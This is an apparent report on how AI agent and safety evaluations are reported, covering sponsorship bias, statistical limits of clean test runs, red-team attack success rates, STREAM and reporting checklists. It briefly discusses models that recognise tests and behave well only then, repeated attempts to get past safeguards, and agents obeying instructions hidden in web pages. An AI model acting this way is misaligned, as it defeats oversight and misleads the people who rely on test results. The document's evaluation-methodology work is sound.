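Medical researchers have measured how often results favour whoever paid for them. The main evidence is a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and medical devices by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. For harms,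 the evidence was too limited to show a difference (0.64 to 2.93).

The cause is disputed. The sponsored studies did not have worse methods by the usual criteria, and they more often had adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checks do not detect. Possible sources include weak comparators, such as the badly dosed antipsychotics, and unpublished failures. Spin probably contributes too, because conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

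A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of treatments they already expect to work. Medical methodologists have also disagreed about how reviewers should treat funding. In 2013, Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, argued that reviewers should include funding as a standard item when they assess a trial's risk of bias. Jonathan Sterne replied that funding is not itself a flaw in a trial, and that reviewers should look for the flaws it may cause, such as selective reporting.

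For agent claims, Sterne's approach is more useful when the developer has published its baseline, its plan and all its results, because a reader can then look for the faults directly. Most developers have not published these, so knowing who paid is one of the few warnings a reader gets. Readers should not use the Cochrane figures to adjust developers' scores downward, because those figures describe how often medical studies came out favourably, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for agents.

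### What to disclose about a validator

A report should name everyone who ran the tests, graded the results and checked the work, and state each one's ties to the developer. Those ties include payment, free computing, stock, recent or promised jobs, and close personal relationships. If a model did the grading, the report should give its exact version and say whether it comes from the same developer as any of the agents tested. For a benchmark, readers need to know who funded it and who had seen the tasks and answers before the test. For a leaderboard, they need to know how many model variants each developer tested privately.

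The report should then state the validator's terms: who chose the scope, which access requests the developer refused, and whether the validator ran the tests itself or only read the developer's results. It should also state who could veto, redact or delay publication, whether anyone did, and whether the conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Transluce plans to document its terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make them easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

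Knowing who checked a result and how independent they were does not establish that they were competent. University researchers with no agent to sell built WebArena, and its grader still accepted plainly wrong answers. Evaluators can also lack experience with a particular model. ARC Prize has no stake in OpenAI's success, but OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in a higher score, was the one that worked out how the standard harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol.

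A report should describe the validator's relevant experience, how long the validator spent learning to run the agent, and how it tested its own method, for example by checking that the grader rejects answers known to be wrong. The developer should have a fixed period to dispute the set-up, and the validator can publish any objections beside the score without having to accept them.

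## Reporting safety claims

Even an independent and competent validator can get a reassuring result from a weak test. Poor elicitation lowers an agent's score, which makes it harder to claim "our agent solved 80% of tasks" but easier to claim "we found no dangerous behaviour". A safety claim therefore needs more detail about the test than a capability claim does, so that readers can judge whether the agent was safe or the test was undemanding.

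### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs and its developer tests it 300 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. Over a million customer runs, that rate would produce 10,000 failures. Medical statisticians use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs at about 3/*n*.

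*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the number of clean, independent runs needed to rule out a given rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The eight published test suites examined in the same paper contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A perfect result on the largest suite rules out failure rates above about 0.14%, which is useful evidence about common kinds of misbehaviour. It provides very little evidence about a catastrophe that might occur once in 100,000 runs, so developers need evidence other than benchmarks for such rare harms.

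Readers can do this arithmetic only if they know how many runs there were and how many failed. In nine public documents from frontier developers, the paper found only one result reported with both exact numbers.

Small failure rates matter more when someone is trying to cause the failure. A developer could accurately report that a safeguard blocks 98% of attacks, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

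### Runs that are not independent

Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, ten from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The clustering formula used for margins of error then gives an effective sample size of about 158, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to roughly 1.9%. If an expert tries 100 prompts in a row, adjusting each based on the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial, not 100.

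The report must also state what it is counting, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not state how many of those were worse than the refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

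The 87% figure can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If half of all forbidden requests have a 4% chance of working and the other half never work, the average is 2%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeed only 49% of the time. But attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances unless the developer notices and blocks them. A developer should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of extrapolating from the first.

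### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, and often summarise their results as an attack success rate. Developers then cite a lower rate as evidence that a new model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that such comparisons often fail because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

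They liken the first fault to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. In one published comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival method. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own method, but the rival method got only one response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so comparing the two rates reveals little about which method is better.

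Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older Llama model a set of plain requests 50 times each to see how much of an attack's success retrying alone could explain. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built methods on the same model. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different judges, but it suggests that a red team should report the success rate from simple repetition.

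The measurements can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that one study treated as forbidden and found that answering only one would clearly break the developer's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones gets a worse safety score without doing anything wrong.

Errors by the judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failed attacks as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

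Red teaming is still useful for finding problems, because a single confirmed failure proves that such a failure can happen, even if its frequency is unknown.

### Whether the test could have found the problem

A judge's errors matter even when it flags no failures. If the judge misses half of all real failures, 300 runs with none flagged rule out only failure rates above 2%, whereas with a perfect judge they would rule out rates above 1%.

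The tester can check the whole procedure with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a red team's campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how well their tests performed on them.

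A test that works on the reference model can miss problems in a model that recognises it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 5% of all other runs. It has a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. With many more tests, the developer would measure a failure rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of what customers would experience. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

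A developer can search the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test, and report how many runs contained them and how the agent behaved in the rest. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because an agent can recognise a test without writing so, and one that mentions a test might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. But if a report doesn't mention the issue, readers can't judge whether the agent's good behaviour in testing is evidence of how it would behave in real use.

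### "No significant difference"

Safety reports often compare a new model with the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performs "comparably" to its predecessor on most categories of disallowed content, defining this as no statistically significant difference. The definition is helpful, but readers who take "comparably" to mean "equally safe" are making an error also found in drug trials, where a nonsignificant difference is mistaken for evidence of equivalence. If one model fails 6 of 300 tests and its successor fails 12, the failure rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant. Detecting a change from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

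OpenAI is clearer about another limit. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, its system card for an earlier model, warns that the test conversations are deliberately difficult and that the error rates do not represent average use.

Misreading "not significant" has more serious consequences when the question is whether a model helps people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on that question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the process of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

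The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

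The paper discusses this weakness in the main text, but its abstract omits it. The abstract gives the two success rates and a P-value of 0.759, but not the interval for the ratio. It concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim is too strong because the primary result does not exclude a 2.6-fold increase, which would be substantial.

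The second half depends on other results. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test). A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

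Emphasizing the secondary results is the cautious choice here, because any benefit to the novice is the danger that the trial was designed to detect. A developer who wanted to reassure readers would quote only "no significant difference". In a drug trial, by contrast, Boutron and colleagues would probably class an emphasis on secondary results as spin.

In other respects the trial is a good model for reporting. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. After the study, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task, but they did this before learning who was in which group, and they disclosed the change. They also disclosed that two funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

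The trial is less informative about current models. In April 2026, SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its question-based tests. This does not show that newer models help novices in the lab, since the 2025 models also did well on such tests. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a null result from mid-2025 is not evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

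Anthropic set a better example of acting on inconclusive evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company had not established that the risk was real, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule the risk out, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

### STREAM

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, has 28 criteria in six groups.

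| Group | What the model report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; the scores that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; the source of the answer key and any checks on it. For human graders: their qualifications, procedure and level of agreement. For a model as grader: its version, its instructions and any comparison with other graders |
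| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards in force and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools, scaffold and limits |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: the participants and their recruitment; their scores and any differences in the test; their time, resources and incentives. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
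| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; the results that would have changed it, and whether anyone registered them beforehand; expected improvements in the near future; the time staff had to consider the results before release; notable doubts or disagreements |

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. For elicitation, listing the methods earns half a point, but a full point requires details such as the time and token limits. The information has to appear in the model report itself, even if it is available elsewhere.

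The most valuable criteria for reporting a safety claim require the developer to state what result would have indicated danger. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the ability to do that work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so further testing is needed. The developer should register these rules before running the test.

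STREAM measures how fully a developer reports a test, so a useless test described in full could get a perfect score. Its first version does not cover red teaming or trials with people, such as the one by Hong and colleagues.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three model reports from spring 2025, all of which predate the standard. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed.

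| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed its conclusion. These are among the details readers most need when a report concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

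Reed and colleagues also show how an omission can change a reader's impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, which requires the model to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others.

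All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The scores cover three reports from one season, so they do not show how well developers report now. A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and OpenAI the highest for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI had a broader set of tests. But the index grades companies across many practices, so readers cannot use it to decide whether a particular safety claim is supported by enough detail.

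### Secrecy and the strength of a claim

Developers have good reasons to keep some test material secret. A detailed question about making a weapon, with its correct answer, could help someone make one. But secrecy also protects a weak test from criticism, and outsiders often cannot tell which purpose it serves.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors could still withhold evidence, but a claim would be weaker if fewer people could check it.

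| Disclosure tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the prompts, code, grading rules and model version | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, because even confidential review is not feasible | Background only, and never "below the danger threshold" or "safe to release" |

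Authors would list every safety claim in a "claim inventory" with its scope, its evidence and the tier they request. Reviewers could reject the request, so authors could not withhold inconvenient evidence just by calling it too dangerous to share. The proposal covers only conference papers. Most developers make their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews, but readers of system cards could apply the same rule.

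The rule limits what others can conclude from a result they have to take on trust, even though the claim may well be true. One objection is that this penalises caution, because a developer whose most realistic weapons test is too dangerous to share would have to make a weaker claim than one with a less realistic public test. But the developer can often move up a tier by showing the test to a government institute. STREAM similarly gives credit for a withheld detail if an independent party has seen it and vouches for it in the report.

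Developers could safely publish much of what they leave out. The number of runs and failures, the hours spent on elicitation and the judge's error rate would not help anyone make a weapon. Publishing prompts that defeat a safeguard, or the dangerous answers themselves, could cause harm. Details of elicitation fall in between because they can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. For these, Reed and colleagues suggest letting a third party confirm that the developer followed good practice. They also note that OpenAI once published sample questions with the sensitive parts removed, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to give no examples.

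When outsiders cannot review the evidence, a developer's warning that a model is dangerous deserves more weight than its assurance that a model is safe. Wrongly restricting a model because of secret test results usually just delays its release, while releasing a dangerous model because of such results could do far more harm. However, warnings about hacking ability can also serve as advertising.

Even a cooperative developer can publish too little for readers to check its safety claims. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and outside bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

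### What developers of deployed agents publish

Those examples come from companies that publish a lot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group. It documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools that businesses use to automate their work.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
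| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just the model | 4 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website adds that 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and that only these four of the 13 had any published safety tests of the agent.

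These figures cover only what developers disclosed, and some had surely run tests that they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The researchers also left out safety results for the underlying models, so the entry for a product built on Claude did not count Anthropic's tests of Claude. This is reasonable because the vendor adds tools, memory and permissions that the model's developer never tested. For example, a model that refuses to write a harmful message may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page once the vendor gives it a browser.

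Vendors sometimes mention a safety test without saying what it found. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, underwent a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

### How medicine reports harms

Drug researchers have had the same problem with rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. In early drug approvals, a lack of observed harm in small trials nonetheless counted as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide helped bring in stricter trials.

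The CONSORT reporting checklist has had an extension on harms since 2004, updated in 2022. Under the 2004 version, authors were supposed to report numbers instead of vague phrases such as "generally well tolerated". Most of its requirements have a direct counterpart for agents.

| In a trial report | In an agent report |
|---|---|
| Which harms the investigators looked for, with definitions | Which actions counted as harmful, such as deleting files outside the task |
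| How they looked, for example by asking every patient or waiting for complaints | Whether testers reviewed every transcript, only the failed runs, or only users' complaints |
| The number of patients in each group | The number of runs for the agent and for the baseline |
| Harms by type and seriousness | Wrong payments, deleted files and leaked data, each counted separately |
| Patients who left the trial because of harm | Runs that a person or a monitor had to stop |

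The number of harms reported depends partly on how people look for them. In clinical trials, investigators usually find more side effects when they ask every patient about a list of symptoms than when they wait for patients to mention them. Similarly, an agent developer who reads only the transcripts of failed runs will miss the runs in which the agent completed its task but caused damage.

A vendor can start reporting harms without a separate safety test by counting them in the runs it used for its capability claim. A report might say, "Our agent completed 400 of 500 tasks. We reviewed all 500 transcripts and found that it deleted files outside the task's scope in three runs (0.6%, 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%), including two of the 400 successes."

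## What existing checklists for AI evaluations require

Several organisations have written checklists for reporting AI evaluations. These cover in detail how to run a test, but most have less detail on how much effort the testers put into the baseline, what the agent cost and who funded the work.

### The main checklists

NIST released its draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and covers agents as well as language models. International guidance published in July still cites the January draft.

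NIST's draft best practices for automated AI benchmarks have three parts, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants testers to write down what they are measuring and how they will use the results. NIST also wants them to report a confidence interval or standard error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. It considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly important, because a model with access can look up the answers.

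NIST also suggests that testers consider publishing the result for each task, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports both but objects that NIST presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests that reword the instructions or simulate tool failures. They also want claims to state whether the agent will assist a person or work unattended, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for an agent that nobody checks.

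These researchers developed the reliability metrics they recommend, so they have an interest in NIST adopting them. But their case for repeated runs is strong, because scores on SWE-bench Verified can vary by several points between identical runs.

The July guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its most useful recommendations are about elicitation. Evaluators should record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. They should also adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another.

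As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It notes that evaluators with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. Separating the tasks prevents evaluators from tuning an agent to the tasks that determine its score, but it makes the score less precise. On a 500-task benchmark, the final score would come from 100 to 150 tasks. For an agent that scores 80%, the margin of error would rise from 3.5 percentage points to between 6.4 and 7.8.

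Another recommendation is to check that results on two to five exploratory tasks are broadly consistent with published scores. The check is meant to detect whether a provider is serving a degraded model, for example because of a software fault or compression, but so few tasks can easily miss the problem. A degraded model that solves 60% of tasks instead of 80% would still solve at least four out of five about a third of the time. If evaluators investigate only surprisingly low scores, they will also miss errors that favour the developer.

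The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, but the guidance has no step for registering a plan and no item on funding or conflicts of interest.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), addresses conflicts of interest by recommending that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It also recommends that they publish the formula or code behind the metric and, if a model did the grading, its version and prompt. If the test questions are too dangerous to release, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the dataset and provide artificial examples.

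The institute wants confidence intervals in almost every report, and warns that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This is sensible advice for readers who see only the two total scores, though a paired comparison could still show that one model is better.

*Evaluation Cards* is a reporting format and a public database. Its developers drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers and turned some of them into a 28-field record. The record specifies what each score measures. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is recorded as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The software flags missing settings and thin documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. It does not give grades, because its purpose is to show readers what is missing.

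Other checklists have narrower aims:

- **Eval Factsheets**, a questionnaire by Bordes and colleagues from 2025, is for people who publish an evaluation. It covers who made the evaluation, what it measures, how it works and what evidence there is that it is valid.
- **VERSIO-AI**, the checklist proposed in *Frontier Lag*, is for academic papers that test AI models.
- ***Audit Cards* (2025)** concerns the auditors. Its template covers their identity, the access they had, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the work.
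- **CONSORT-AI**, from 2020, adds 14 items to the CONSORT checklist for trials of medical treatments that involve AI. Investigators have to give the algorithm's version, explain how people used its output and report any analysis of its errors.

PREP-Eval, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and STREAM go deeper into preregistration, faulty tasks and tests of dangerous capabilities respectively.

The table compares the five checklists that cover the widest range of questions. The NIST column follows the draft's numbered practices, and the last column combines CONSORT-AI with the general CONSORT items it extends.

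| Subject | NIST draft | Network guidance | ISED post | *Evaluation Cards* | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Comparable conditions across models | Consider people or other models as a baseline | How the score compares with other models' scores | Baselines are in the framework; software flags differences in set-up | Full details of the comparator |
| Metric | The ability being measured and the intended use | The metric, how it combines attempts, and the reasons | The formula or code, and the reasons | The scoring rule for each result | Primary outcome set in advance, and any changes |
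| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Confidence intervals in almost every report | The flag for disagreement ignores sampling error | Confidence interval for the effect |
| Cost | Cost control in designing the test | The evaluator's own budget | No item | Limits on agent runs | No item |
| Scaffold | Covered, as part of agent testing | Agents are out of scope | Settings and prompts of the system tested | The harness and evaluation plan | Algorithm version and how people used it |
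| Funding | No separate practice | No item | Potential conflicts of interest | No separate signal | Sources of funding and the funders' role |
| Validator | No separate practice | Checks on model graders, but not on independence | The evaluator's relationship with the developer | Developer, outsider or both, as reported by the source | Who assessed the outcomes, and whether they knew the treatment |

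The AI checklists largely agree on reporting uncertainty. They differ more on funding disclosure, which medical journals have long required. Their guidance on cost is the least developed. The network advises evaluators to control testing costs, but following this advice does not show customers what the agent costs to use.

### Which checklists leave out agents

The network explicitly excludes tests of agents. It says that many of its practices still apply, but that agents raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environment they run in. For these questions, it refers evaluators to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol, and the work by Rabanser, Zhu and their colleagues on reliability and benchmark design.

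Its guidance also leaves out red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much AI helps people. It therefore doesn't cover most of the safety claims in a typical model report. It also doesn't address how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still draw an exaggerated conclusion.

These limits reflect uncertainty about how to test agents. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that network members agreed evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but had no settled view on how. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further guidance with particular attention to agents.

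The other checklists can cover agents, with some limits. NIST's draft includes them, and *Evaluation Cards* requires three extra fields for them, on the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. CONSORT-AI applies only if the agent is part of a health treatment in a randomised trial, but its items on the comparator and the primary outcome would still suit other trials, such as one of a coding agent at work.

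Guidance on randomised trials outside medicine is at an earlier stage. The network refers evaluators to preliminary suggestions from the research organisation RAND. The US standards agency, NIST, announced a separate draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and opened it for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means how much such a system improves what people can do.

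### The Evals Consensus exercise

In June 2026, a project called Evals Consensus published guidance on how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. To develop it, the project surveyed 121 people twice about 32 evaluation practices, and they agreed on 27. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project also held a public consultation and published a statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world.

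The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This reduces the influence that outspoken participants would have in a meeting. But some participants may move towards the majority because they see they are outnumbered, so second-round agreement can overstate how many people were persuaded.

A practice can also win the panel's overall support while one group rejects it. If the threshold were 75%, for example, a practice could pass with 30 of the 121 participants opposed, and those 30 might include every participant from an AI developer. Agreement on 27 practices therefore does not show that developers, auditors and regulators each accepted them. The signed statement does not show this either, because people who disagree with a statement usually don't sign it.

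According to AISI, participants in the network's discussions with industry did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare, but evaluations vary so much that some fields will not fit every evaluation. The discussions also left open how much to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities.

Participants were also unsure whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Supporters think a risk model ties a test to a concrete danger, but many tests on public benchmarks do not measure a risk. The last dispute was over what evaluators should do first when they lack time and money. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute has since suggested that evaluators begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

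The similarity between the checklists is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the same people worked on several of them. David Manheim is an author of *Evaluation Cards* and, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus. Anka Reuel, a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, also worked on PREP-Eval.

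### How much current reports disclose

*Evaluation Cards* reports the largest audit of current practice, covering about 102,000 results from 30 organisations on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It groups the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checks each for the minimum information needed to repeat the test.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one field needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
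| Agent results lacking an evaluation plan and run limits | 100% |
| Typical (median) share of documentation fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

Developers disclosed less than outside parties in the 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers filled in none.

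These figures describe the database, not everything the organisations published. *Evaluation Cards* gathered many results by converting files from other evaluation software and scraping leaderboards. If a company described its run limits in a footnote that the software did not read, the database would record them as missing. This may partly explain the rate of exactly 100% for agents. The missing fields also vary in importance. The two most commonly missing were maximum output length and temperature, and some reasoning models do not let users set a temperature.

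The median of 10.7% is probably the least informative figure. Much of the documentation comes from separate "benchmark cards", and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark almost certainly had no card, which would leave many of its fields empty. The low median therefore reflects the database's coverage as much as how well benchmark builders document their work.

The single source for the 98.2% of results was usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The higher rate for agents is still a concern, because choosing the scaffold gives developers more ways to influence those scores.

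The 51.9% figure for disagreement needs the most caution. It applies to the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric. Of the roughly 900 pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by more than 5%, most likely because most of the pairs had no matching metrics to compare. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to how often organisations disagree, but it comes from a small, non-random set of results.

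Some of the disagreement is also due to chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and two organisations test it in exactly the same way, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. The 5% threshold does not depend on a benchmark's size, so the audit cannot separate chance differences from those caused by a different scaffold or budget.

A much smaller audit avoided the problems of scraped data because the auditor read the papers. It covered twelve well-known papers, eight that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question-and-answer benchmarks. The auditor scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it identified the benchmark, the harness and the model's settings, reported costs, and broke down failures.

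The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older kind 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment, for example by publishing a hash of the exact package in which the tests ran. Without a full record of the environment, someone repeating the test may use a different version of a program and get a different score.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so it is unknown how closely a second auditor would have agreed. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, but it takes no fine judgement to see that eight papers give no cost figure. The papers are a small selection of famous benchmarks. A low disclosure score does not mean that a paper's results are wrong.

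Both audits found that reports on agents leave out much of what determined the score. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the audits have different weaknesses, so this shared finding is sound.

### Questions the checklists leave out

None of these checklists seems to require reporting how much effort went into the baseline compared with the agent being promoted. The network calls for a record of the settings that evaluators tried, and CONSORT requires a full description of the comparator. A developer could satisfy both after testing 20 versions of its own scaffold and one of its rival's. The report would describe the two final set-ups accurately, but readers would not learn about the difference in effort.

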